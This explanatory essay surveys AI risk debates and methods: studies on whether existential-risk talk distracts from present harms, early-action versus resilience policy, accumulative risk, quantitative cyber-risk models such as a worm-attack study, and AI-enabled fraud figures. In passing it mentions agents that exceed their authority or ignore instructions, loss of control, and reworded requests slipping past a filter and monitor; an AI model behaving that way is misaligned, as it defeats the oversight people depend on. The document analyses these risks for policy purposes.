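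*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the causal steps in the distraction argument. In one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, which then draw attention away from present harms. But the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and it would also explain why more people began to worry about existential risk. Even if the talk did attract money, people would not necessarily neglect present harms as a result. The paper accepts that technology executives could cause a distraction when they resist regulation and recommend self-regulation instead, but it questions whether talk of existential risk made those executives prominent.

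Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether narratives about existential risk from AI distract people from its immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants from the US. The second, in May, had 1,500 from the US and 1,500 from the UK, and the third, in June, had 4,800 from the US. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

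Three groups of participants read five headlines with short introductions, about either the existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

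The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the latter rise was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. Every group in the third study rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

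One result fitted the critics' view. In the second study, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but after correction this narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.051, against a limit of 0.05). In the larger third study, people who had read those headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher, which was indistinguishable from no effect. Overall, Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms.

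These experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the critics' claim, that frightening people about the future makes them care less about the present. They provide much less evidence about institutions. A participant could rate every danger highly without having to rate another lower, whereas a parliament that spends a month on one bill cannot spend it on another. Hoes concluded cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025) that the discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as open questions. It cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

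In 2025 the AI Security Institute chose to focus on security rather than bias, which shows that a public body can drop a present harm. But this is a poor example of distant risks drawing attention away from present ones, because the minister's reasons included fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms too.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns about extinction have failed to engage the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to picture exponential growth. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises more when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, campaigners who fear an extreme outcome have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

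Priorities also depend on where people live. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) discusses the UK House of Lords' view that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation. It argues that neither focus properly captures the harms that poorer countries face. Kenya, for example, had suffered from organised misinformation even before large language models existed.

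### The case for acting early

Twenty-five researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, argued for early action in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024). They argue that very powerful AI could arrive within this decade or the next, though they do not claim to know when, and that governments still lack the institutions to prevent its misuse. Society took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and they think AI may not allow that much time. They conclude that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon.

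If a catastrophe gives little statistical warning, a government that waits for incidents may learn of the danger too late. Whether it should prepare earlier still depends on the cost. If a programme would halve the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, and that chance is 1% a year, the programme prevents an expected loss of $500 million a year. If the chance is 0.1%, it prevents only $50 million. The programme would therefore be well worth $100 million a year at the higher probability, but not at the lower one. Ten years without a catastrophe would hardly help the government tell which probability is right.

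Bengio, Hinton and colleagues reduce this problem by recommending policies that take effect when AI reaches certain capabilities. If progress is slow, the strict requirements never apply and impose little burden. They also propose whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports, which are easy to justify because they demand little and are useful under most assumptions. They want companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and governments to be ready to halt the development of dangerous systems. These measures are more demanding and need stronger evidence, since a mistaken halt would delay medical and scientific benefits.

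They reject the idea that addressing present harms and addressing future ones are alternatives. They write that discrimination and misinformation are already evident, and that present and emerging risks often share mechanisms and solutions. Incident reporting is plausibly a shared solution, because it can record both a biased decision and an agent that ignored its instructions. Restrictions on the most powerful models are less plausibly one, because much present harm comes from cheap and widely available models.

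### The case for resilience first

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the view that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity. They think it may transform society, but over decades and under human control. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing useful products and from the slow process of organisations adopting them. Electric power took nearly forty years to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and working practices. A jump in test scores therefore does not produce an equally sudden jump in economic effects. The thesis does not depend on models staying weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they told readers who had accepted it because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them that they might have misunderstood it.

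They advise policymakers to prioritise resilience, which is a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Measures that build it include early warning systems, stronger defences for critical software, a healthy free press, and better screening of orders for dangerous biological material. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to restrict powerful AI to a few actors through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models.

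They argue, in part, that a model asked for a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a user selling shoes from one trying to steal a password. An email filter or a secure browser can stop the theft without judging the writer's intentions. Nonproliferation may also make society more fragile by increasing its dependence on a few models.

Most of these measures are useful whether or not AI ever becomes uncontrollable, which is a great advantage when experts disagree. One exception is the promotion of competition and open-weight models, which Narayanan and Kapoor also count as resilience but accept could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Whether promoting them is useful therefore depends on which view of AI turns out to be right.

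The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the labour market but not their view of safety. He argued that AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers don't expect, and that this justifies extraordinary government action to keep some products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They agree that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They think restricting access can help briefly. But they say open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so governments should use the delay to strengthen defences.

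They support this with the history of computer security. Automated tools have long found far more software flaws than any person could. These tools were free to download and became a standard part of defence. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because older tools mostly left the later stages of an attack to a skilled person, whereas an AI agent can attempt some of those too. The AI-enabled cyberattacks of 2026 are better evidence on this question than the older tools.

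Slow adoption makes sudden unemployment less of a worry, but it is a serious problem for defence. A criminal can use a new model on the day of its release, while a hospital has to find the money, test each repair and avoid interrupting patient care. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has a poor record on this sort of sustained, coordinated work. That makes the resilience strategy less certain to succeed, since it relies on many institutions acting well, whereas a restriction on access may need only a handful of companies to comply.

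Bengio, Hinton and colleagues doubt that resilience would be enough against much more capable AI. Their research plan includes it, but they expect that AI systems will eventually be able to get around people's defences. Stronger defences would then have to use AI, and people would first need to know how to make that AI safe. The two camps disagree less about nearer threats. The 2026 survey by Bengio and colleagues also recommends building resilience, finds that measures in one domain can reinforce those in another, and notes that AI can help detect attacks and speed up the development of medical treatments.

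A legal scholar's review in Jotwell, a journal in which academics recommend new work, warns that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic intervention does not extend to laws on harms that AI causes now, such as deepfakes. A government that cited "normal technology" as a reason not to regulate those harms would be misusing the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor think that discrimination, inequality and the erosion of democracy matter more than catastrophic risks if AI is a normal technology.

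### Decisive and accumulative risk

The debate so far has treated present harms and extreme ones as competitors for attention. Kasirzadeh proposes that present harms could be a cause of the most extreme kind. Her subject is existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. She distinguishes two paths to it:

- Decisive risk is the possibility that a superintelligent AI system causes an abrupt, overwhelming event. In a well-known thought experiment, a system with the goal of making paperclips takes control of the world's resources to make more of them.
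- Accumulative risk is the possibility that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some further event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

On the decisive path, harm starts from one system and spreads rapidly through everything connected to it. On the accumulative path, many ordinary AI systems each damage a part of society, and damage to one part weakens the others. For example, false information reduces trust in government, which makes it harder for the government to manage an economic crisis.

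Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fabricated media has ruined public debate, surveillance is everywhere, and criminals use insecure household devices to attack infrastructure. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

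Her idea would join the two categories if present harms made an extreme outcome more likely, and by enough to affect decisions. In the invented example, suppose the thousand yearly incidents weaken institutions enough to raise the chance of the $100 billion event from 1% to 1.1%. The incidents then have a hidden expected cost of $100 million a year, on top of the $1 billion they cost directly. If the chance rises to 2%, the hidden cost is another $1 billion, and a government that ignored the connection would count only half the benefit of preventing fraud. If the chance does not rise, there is no hidden cost.

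Nobody has measured this effect. Kasirzadeh says researchers still need methods for identifying dangerous thresholds and calculating how small risks combine, and she proposes computer simulations as a next step. She says only some social harms have existential implications, but she gives no firm rule for telling which. Until researchers develop those methods, almost any social harm could be called a contribution to existential risk.

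The 2040 story is also weaker support than it first appears. Her definition allows a modest event to cause the final collapse, but the one in the story is a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, which would be a catastrophe even for a healthy society. The accumulated harms explain why society doesn't recover, but a reader who doubts that such an attack is possible has no reason to accept the rest of the story.

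Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic shows that a local problem can become global, but it ended without a permanent collapse. It is therefore poor evidence for the last and most important step in the argument, from global disruption to permanent collapse. Narayanan and Kapoor share her concern about gradual damage to institutions. They think such damage would be extremely serious but is unlikely to be existential.

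In an earlier paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that today's AI could make other existential risks worse, for instance by leaving governments less able to cooperate in a nuclear crisis. This claim is more modest than the claim that AI's own accumulated effects could bring down civilisation, and it is easier to defend because it requires fewer steps. They acknowledge that their argument also lacks numbers.

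Kasirzadeh's distinction still does more than relabel present harms, because the two paths call for different kinds of oversight. She recommends central control of advanced AI, similar to the control of nuclear weapons, to address decisive risk. For accumulative risk, she recommends a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for signs that trouble at one bank could spread to others. Such a network could begin to test her hypothesis on a small scale, for example by checking whether hospitals hit by several cyberattacks take longer to recover from the next one.

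## How a capability is turned into a risk estimate

The 1% yearly chance of catastrophe in the examples above was an assumption. To find a better-supported figure, researchers break the risk into quantities they can estimate separately, such as how many people might attempt an attack and what share of them could carry it out. These estimates link a test score, which only measures what a model can do, to an amount of damage.

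### The steps and the formula

The work usually goes as follows:

1. Choose one harm, such as a cyberattack that costs $10 billion.
2. List the actors who might cause it, from lone hobbyists to states.
3. Find the hardest step for them, which specialists call the bottleneck.
4. Estimate how much AI would help them with that step.
5. Multiply by the number of actors, the share willing to try and the damage per attack.
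6. Subtract the baseline, which is the damage to expect without the new capability.

The bottleneck matters because AI adds little risk if it only helps with things attackers can already do. Suppose an attack has an easy part that 90% of attackers can manage and a hard part that 1% can manage. If the two skills are independent, 0.9% of attackers can do both. A model that lets everyone do the easy part raises this to 1%, but a model that lets 10% do the hard part raises it to 9%.

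The multiplication in step five looks like this:

Expected yearly damage = sum over actor types of (number × yearly share willing to try × share capable × damage per attack)

In an invented case with one type of actor, 2,000 people have the relevant training, and each year 0.05% of them (one person) would be willing to attempt an attack that causes $10 billion in damage. Only 1% are capable of it. The expected damage is 2,000 × 0.0005 × 0.01 × $10 billion, or $0.1 billion a year. If a new AI model raises the capable share to 10%, the expected damage rises to $1 billion a year. The model's marginal risk is the difference, $0.9 billion a year.

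The table shows how this result changes with the assumptions.

| Case | Willing each year | Capable | Damage per attack | Expected yearly damage | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the new model | 0.05% | 1% | $10 billion | $0.1 billion | None |
| With the new model | 0.05% | 10% | $10 billion | $1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| The model also tempts twice as many people to try | 0.1% | 10% | $10 billion | $2 billion | $1.9 billion |
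| The model also helps defenders to halve the damage | 0.05% | 10% | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.4 billion |

The formula assumes that the willing people are as capable as everyone else. They may be less capable if the best specialists have good jobs they don't want to lose, or more capable if the willing people work for a hostile state.

Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. If a free model had already raised the capable share to 8%, the new one would add only two percentage points, or $0.2 billion a year. A company deciding whether to release the new model might reasonably look at that $0.2 billion, but a government planning its defences needs to know the full $1 billion because it faces the total risk, whoever added to it. If nine models in a row each raised the capable share by one point, each developer could truthfully report a marginal risk of $0.1 billion while the total rose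 by $0.9 billion.

Marginal risk can be negative. If defenders used the new model to cut the damage per attack below $1 billion, the expected damage would be lower than before the model existed.

### The worm model

John Halstead and Luca Righetti's GovAI study of computer worms is a detailed published example of this method. They examine how much the economic risk from "data-damaging" worms, which encrypt, wipe or corrupt the data they find, would rise if AI helped more people build them.

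Halstead and Righetti chose worms partly because two of them, WannaCry and NotPetya, were plausibly the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever. Both followed an unusual leak in April 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). North Korea used some of these tools in WannaCry on 12 May, and Russia used some in NotPetya on 27 June. WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers and cost perhaps $1 billion to $4 billion. NotPetya infected about 670,000 and cost roughly $10 billion.

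The WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks could both have been much worse. WannaCry contained an accidental "kill switch", which a researcher discovered within hours, and Russia had designed NotPetya to confine the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion.

Even the historical figures are uncertain. The estimate for NotPetya relies mainly on an academic study that added $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight companies to a $7.3 billion fall in revenue among businesses further along their supply chains. The total may be too high, because competitors may have gained some of the lost sales. It may also be too low, because the study left out governments and Ukrainian companies, and Ukraine had about three-quarters of the infections. A less reliable calculation, based on a claim by Ukraine's finance minister, gives only $2.6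 billion.

The other reason for choosing worms was that they seem to have a single main bottleneck, the exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Halstead and Righetti call an exploit "elite" if it works without any action by the victim, gives the attacker extensive control, and is effective against more than 10 million systems. They argue that making an elite exploit is much harder than everything else involved in building a worm that uses one. By contrast, espionage and attacks on infrastructure such as the power grid require a wider range of skills.

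The 2017 leak is good evidence for this, because it gave attackers elite exploits and two major worms followed within three months. The study's dataset contains no other major worm after 2008. Prices are further evidence, since brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit and would hardly do so if thousands of hobbyists could make one.

But the leak also shows that the remaining work is difficult. Anyone could get the stolen tools, yet the only major destructive worms came from states, and North Korea's had many errors. Less skilled people might therefore still be unable to finish a worm if an AI model helped them only with exploits. Halstead and Righetti think a model good enough to write elite exploits would probably help with the other tasks too, since both kinds of work depend on general programming ability.

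They also had to estimate who would want to release a worm. Individual hackers regularly did so between 1998 and 2005, some apparently just to show off their skill. Better email filters and faster software updates later made such attacks too difficult for most of them. This history suggests that many people would try again if AI made it easier. It is weaker evidence that they would choose to cause billions of dollars in damage, because most of the early worms did not destroy data.

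For each class of actor, the study's formula is:

Expected damage = capability × willingness × damage

Willingness here means the chance that at least one member of the class would launch an attack within a year if able to. The number of actors is therefore already included in willingness and does not appear separately. If *p* is capability times willingness for one class, the chance of an attack from any class is:

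P(at least one attack) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₅)

Multiplying this by the damage gives the expected cost of the first major attack. Halstead and Righetti left out later attacks because the first might inspire imitators or lead to better defences, and they had no good way to model either effect.

### What the survey found

Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments) with help from the Forecasting Research Institute. The first wave, in July and August 2025, had 13 superforecasters and 8 experts. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 13 superforecasters but only 4 experts. Participants read a 16-page version of the study without its probability estimates, so that those numbers would not influence their answers.

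The table gives median estimates for the following year without better AI. Each cell lists Halstead and Righetti's estimate, then the experts' and the superforecasters'.

| Actor | Estimated number | At least one is willing | Can make an elite exploit | Can do the remaining work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hacker | About 1 million | 99% / 90% / 99% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% / 1% |
| Individual professional hacker | 10,000 to 100,000 | 85% / 85% / 99% | 0.1% / 0% / 0.5% | 8% / 0% / 7% |
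| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 100 to 1,000 | 4% / 60% / 90% | 6% / 1% / 25% | 33% / 5% / 50% |
| Team of 100 state-level hackers | 10 to 50 | 4% / 57% / 18% | 33% / 27% / 70% | 100% / 55% / 95% |
| Team of 1,000 state-level hackers | About 5 | 3% / 35% / 5% | 95% / 94% / 95% | 100% / 98% / 99% |

In all three sets of estimates, the people most willing to release a worm cannot build one, while the states with that ability are less willing to use it. AI would be dangerous mainly because it could enable people who already want to release a worm to build one.

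The estimates differ widely on how willing the more capable actors are. Multiplying the medians for each class and combining the classes gives a rough baseline chance of an attack in a given year of about 4% on Halstead and Righetti's figures, 26% on the superforecasters' and 38% on the experts'. The historical record includes no major worm from 2018 to 2023, which favours the lower estimates. Six years without one would have a 77% chance if the yearly risk were 4%, but only a 6% chance if it were 38%. This check is crude because multiplying medians does not reproduce any one person's view and the expert figures come from four people.

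To estimate the effect of AI, Halstead and Righetti imagined a study that found frontier AI enables 25% of moderately skilled individual hackers to develop elite exploits after three months of full-time work. They assumed by default that the model was open-weight and had no safeguards.

Under that scenario, the expected damage from the first major worm rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The respondents also estimated the overall risk directly, without using the formula. Their median probability of at least one $10 billion worm attack in 2026 roughly tripled, and the study summarises the direct estimates as a three- to fivefold increase in risk. It puts the increase in total yearly damage at two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

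The direct estimates look high compared with past losses. If better AI raises annual damage at most fivefold, to at least $10 billion, respondents must have expected at least $2 billion a year without it. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost around $11 billion, which averages less than $1 billion a year from 2009 to 2025. However, respondents may have been allowing for a rare worm that costs $100 billion, and the absence of one in such a short record is little evidence against that possibility.

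The formula's result could be too low because it treats all the members of a class as equally capable, so in effect either all of them can build a worm or none can. If 20 professional hackers are willing to build one and each independently has a 25% chance of being able to, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99% (1 − 0.75²⁰), whereas treating them as a single unit gives 25%. Halstead and Righetti say in a footnote that a separate term for the number of actors might have been better.

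The respondents disagreed most about the willingness of states and the capability of mid-level groups. Some experts gave states such as North Korea and Iran a 1% to 5% chance of being able to make elite exploits, and others gave them more than 50%. Of these two questions, better technical evidence could readily settle only the one about capability.

They also disagreed about remedies. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that keeping a model closed, with safeguards, would reduce the risk compared with releasing it as an open-weight model, and that giving trusted defenders a four-month head start before an open-weight release would also help. But respondents noted that skilled attackers could probably get around the safeguards, and several doubted that four months would be long enough.

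The forecasts of when AI would reach the imagined test result now look too late. The median expert expected it in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. When they answered, AI models were good at finding flaws but weak at writing exploits. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos improved greatly at writing exploits, and Halstead and Righetti now call both forecasts conservative.

The scenario has not necessarily arrived, because it requires that many moderately skilled people can get this help, and when the study came out Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards. Halstead and Righetti had not examined Mythos's exploit-writing in depth either. They think it is hard to rule out that an open-weight model of the same ability would fit the scenario. If open-weight models remain less than a year behind the best closed ones, such a model could appear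 by 2027.

### Bayesian networks and fault trees

The worm formula multiplies a few numbers, which makes it easy to check but leaves out many connections between them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more flexible tool, the Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each circle stands for an uncertain quantity and arrows show which quantities influence others. Each quantity has a table of probabilities that depend on the quantities pointing to it. When new evidence about one quantity arrives, the network updates the probabilities of the quantities connected to it.

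The invented case above can show how this works. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a new model raises the capable share to 10%, and an 80% chance that it leaves the share at 1%. They have a test that a dangerous model passes 90% of the time and a harmless one passes 30% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it is dangerous becomes:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%

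If the model passes the test, the expected damage rises from $0.28 billion a year to about $0.49 billion. If it fails, the expected damage falls to about $0.13 billion. Calling every model that passes "dangerous" would overstate the risk, because more than half of them would be harmless under these assumptions.

Networks can also handle steps that depend on a common cause. If AI has a 50% chance of solving each of two steps independently, it has a 25% chance of solving both. But if both steps need the same programming skill, the chance of solving both could be close to 50%. The worm study raises this possibility for exploits and the rest of a worm.

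Jackson and colleagues apply the approach to phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving away passwords or money. They consider how AI makes phishing messages more realistic, personal and numerous, and how it helps block them. They aim to show how to turn a general worry into a set of things to measure, and do not claim to have found the point at which the risk becomes unacceptable.

A team led by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, made a larger attempt. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian networks to model nine types of cyberattack. Each network has four main factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the probability of success and the damage. The team linked these factors to scores on two cybersecurity tests, Cybench and BountyBench, so that a better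 score leads to a new estimate of harm.

For one of the nine scenarios, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Unlike the worm survey, this form of the Delphi method let the experts revise their answers after hearing other views. The team then ran Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer picks a value for each factor from the range the experts gave and multiplies the values to get a total. Repeating this many times produces a range of possible totals.

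Current AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. In some of these, AI mainly allowed more attacks, and in others it mainly made attacks more successful or more damaging. Judging cyber risk only by whether a model can break into a computer would therefore miss some of these effects.

The numbers have weaker support. To cover all nine scenarios, the team used language models to simulate experts. The models' probability estimates were close to those of the human experts, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower. The models' estimates also showed less uncertainty, especially about highly capable AI, where the human experts disagreed most, but that isn't evidence that they were more accurate. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

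They defend publishing the figures anyway, because experts can then see exactly where they disagree. Halstead and Righetti share this aim but prefer fewer factors. They cite evidence that simple models usually forecast at least as well as complex ones when data is scarce, and they warn that every extra factor gives researchers another choice that can influence the result. A sensible compromise is to use a simple formula for the total and a network for the steps where the evidence interacts.

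Fault trees, which trace an accident back to its possible causes, are better suited to questions about safeguards. If an accident requires several failures, analysts multiply their probabilities. If any one failure is enough, they calculate the chance that at least one happens.

For example, suppose a model gives a user harmful help only if a filter and an account monitor both fail, with probabilities of 10% and 20%. If the failures are independent, the chance of this is 2%. If the user also has a 3% chance of getting the same help from another model, the total chance is 1 − (0.98 × 0.97), or about 5%. Improving the filter would not reduce the larger risk, which comes from the other model.

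The calculation is accurate only if the filter and the monitor fail independently. A reworded request that gets past the filter might also get past the monitor, which would raise the chance on that route from 2% to as much as 10%. Engineers can often estimate such joint failures in aircraft from years of operation, but an attacker deliberately looks for the combination of failures that the designers missed.

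### A national risk assessment

Governments already compare floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks by rating how likely each is and how much harm it would do. *Horizon 2* (2025), by the charity Good Ancestors, reports a survey that applied similar ratings to AI in Australia, using a method from the UK's National Risk Assessment. The charity asked 64 experts about five threats: unreliable AI agents, agents that exceed their authority, misuse of open-weight models, wider access to dangerous capabilities, and loss of control.

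The experts estimated the chance that each threat would cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years. The threshold for moderate harm was more than nine deaths, more than 18 casualties, or more than A$20 million in economic costs. They separately rated how severe the harm would be if it occurred.

Survey respondents rated misuse of open-weight models and unreliable agents as the most likely threats, and loss of control as the most severe, with a median rating of over 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in damage. But their top priority was access to dangerous capabilities, according to The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), which describes the same survey. They gave this a 40% to 50% chance of occurring and estimated that it would cause 201 to 1,000 deaths or $2 billion to $20 billion in yearly damage if it did. They gave loss of control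 a 10% to 20% chance.

Unlike the worm model, this method puts AI on the same scale as other national dangers. The Strategist compares loss of control to a pandemic in both likelihood and consequence. A minister who has to divide a budget between hospitals, flood defences and AI needs this kind of comparison.

The ratings do not show how the harm would come about. Two experts could both choose 40% to 50% while one was thinking of cyberattacks and the other of biological weapons, and readers could not tell from the ratings which to prepare for. The bands are also very wide, since the top of the damage range is ten times the bottom. The 40% to 50% is the chance of harm above the low "moderate" threshold, not the chance of hundreds of deaths.

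Between 78% and 93% of the experts, depending on the threat, called the government's existing measures inadequate. The finding is relevant to policy, but Good Ancestors used the survey to argue for an Australian AI Act and an AI safety institute, so a survey by an organisation with no position on those proposals would be more persuasive.

### Where the estimates break down

All these methods cover only the pathways that someone has thought of. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a worm might do severe damage without an elite exploit, such as by combining weaker ones or changing its own code as it spreads. If one of these routes is easier, the danger could arrive before any model meets their test. Their formula counts human attackers, so it leaves out damage that an AI agent causes without anyone intending it. Including more pathways helps, but summing their totals can count the same attacker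 twice.

Willingness is even harder to estimate than capability, because no test of an AI model can measure it. For teams of ten experienced hackers, the worm survey's median estimates of willingness ranged from 4% to 90%. Past behaviour is an uncertain guide. In 2008 a criminal group released the Conficker worm, which infected about 10 million computers but attracted so much attention that the group never used them for a major attack. Other criminals might be less cautious. The worm model also keeps willingness constant when AI improves, although people who would never spend a year on an attack might try one that took a weekend.

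Defenders also respond to attacks. After the worms of the early 2000s, Microsoft began issuing regular security updates and changed the default settings in Windows XP, which raised the share of users with up-to-date software from 5% to 90%. The worm model's main calculation assumes that AI brings no benefit to defence. That assumption is reasonable for estimating how bad things could get, but the result is not a forecast. AI could also help attackers first, with defenders catching up once they have installed security updates.

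Multiplying uncertain factors together compounds their uncertainty. Suppose each of the four factors in the invented case could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the result could be wrong by a factor of about nine in either direction, so the $0.9 billion estimate would represent a range from $0.1 billion to $8 billion. Such an estimate can still help someone distinguish a $1 billion problem from a $100 billion one, but it is too imprecise to show that a safeguard has reduced the risk by 20%.

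Asking more people reduces some errors but not those they share. Everyone in the worm survey read a briefing by the researchers whose model they were assessing, and some of the experts had commented on earlier drafts. Superforecasters earned their good record on questions that soon had clear answers, but most of the worm questions depend on an imagined study and may never be answered.

Separate risk estimates can also imply a combined risk that the people who made them might not accept. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave each of 24 AI risks a more than 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm, even if governments and organisations made practical, cost-effective efforts to prevent it. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 70%. The risks surely overlap, which would make the true figure lower, but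 the individual ratings aren't enough to work out how much lower.

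## Fraud, political influence and use by states

The worm study estimated the chance of events that have hardly ever happened. Fraud happens millions of times a year, but it is also hard to measure. Someone who loses money to a voice on the phone often cannot tell whether the voice was real, and most victims never report the loss to the agencies that compile national figures.

### How AI changes fraud

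Fraud takes a lot of work because a scammer has to find people, write to them, answer their doubts and keep up a false identity, sometimes for months. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes criminal groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to do this work. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion in 2025 to cryptocurrency investment scams, which these groups largely run.

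A language model can do much of the writing in a scam. According to the FBI, scammers use AI to produce thousands of conversations that differ from victim to victim. They also use it to create fake profiles, make videos of celebrities recommending an investment, and clone the voices of company directors or relatives. People have faked audio and video for decades, but good fakes used to take skill and time.

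Suppose, hypothetically, that one in 1,000 people who receive a personal approach pays a scammer $500, so each approach brings in 50 cents on average. If a worker's time costs $1 per approach, the scam loses money. If a model does the work for 5 cents, the scam makes a profit, and it would still break even with one victim in 10,000. Cheaper content can therefore make it worthwhile to target people whom scammers previously ignored, such as those with little money or speakers of less common languages. Other costs may not fall as much, because a scammer still needs a way to receive the money and hide it from the bank.

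Financial losses also don't measure all of the harm. The FBI describes job applicants who disguise their voices in online interviews, possibly with deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video). Victims reported losing only about $13 million to employment scams involving AI, but the applicants' usual aim appears to be access to the employer's computer network.

### How much fraud involves AI

Most of the large figures in news coverage count all fraud, whether or not AI was involved. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) estimates from a survey of 5,173 adults that Americans lost at least $68 billion to scams in 2025. *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report* (Tennant, 2026) gives the total recorded by the banking association UK Finance. The City of London Police's much smaller count, cited in an article by Brian Sims, includes only reports that name AI. The table separates counts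 of all fraud from counts of reports naming AI.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Cases | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | 2025 | All complaints of internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion |
| FBI | 2025 | Complaints with AI-related information | 22,364 | $893 million |
| Gallup | 2025 | All scams on US adults | About 15.1 million victims | At least $68 billion |
| Gallup | 2025 | Scams that respondents said included AI or a deepfake | 12% of scams | No estimate |
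| Tennant | 2025 | All reported fraud in the UK | Over 4 million | Almost £1.3 billion |
| Sims | 2025–26 | UK fraud reports in which victims named AI as a factor | 956 | £9.6 million |

AI-related complaints made up 2.2% of the FBI's total and 4.3% of the losses. Their average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Most of this gap comes from investment scams, which involve large losses with or without AI and account for 71% of the AI-related losses. Without them, the average loss is about $14,500 for AI-related complaints and $13,100 for all complaints, so the gap does not show that AI doubles what a scammer can steal. The best-known AI fraud, a cloned voice of a relative in distress, falls into a category with losses of just over $5 million.

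The FBI reports that investment scams caused more than $8 billion in losses, of which victims linked only $632 million to AI. It says this shows that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the gap could also exist because most of the scams used no AI. Victims can also mistakenly blame a deepfake when none was used.

Gallup's 12% is the most useful figure for how common AI is in scams, because Gallup included scams that nobody had reported. It is still imprecise, since only about one respondent in ten described a scam, leaving around 60 cases. Scams involving AI may cost more or less than the average, so multiplying the 12% by $68 billion would give a poor estimate of their total cost (about $8 billion, nine times the FBI's figure).

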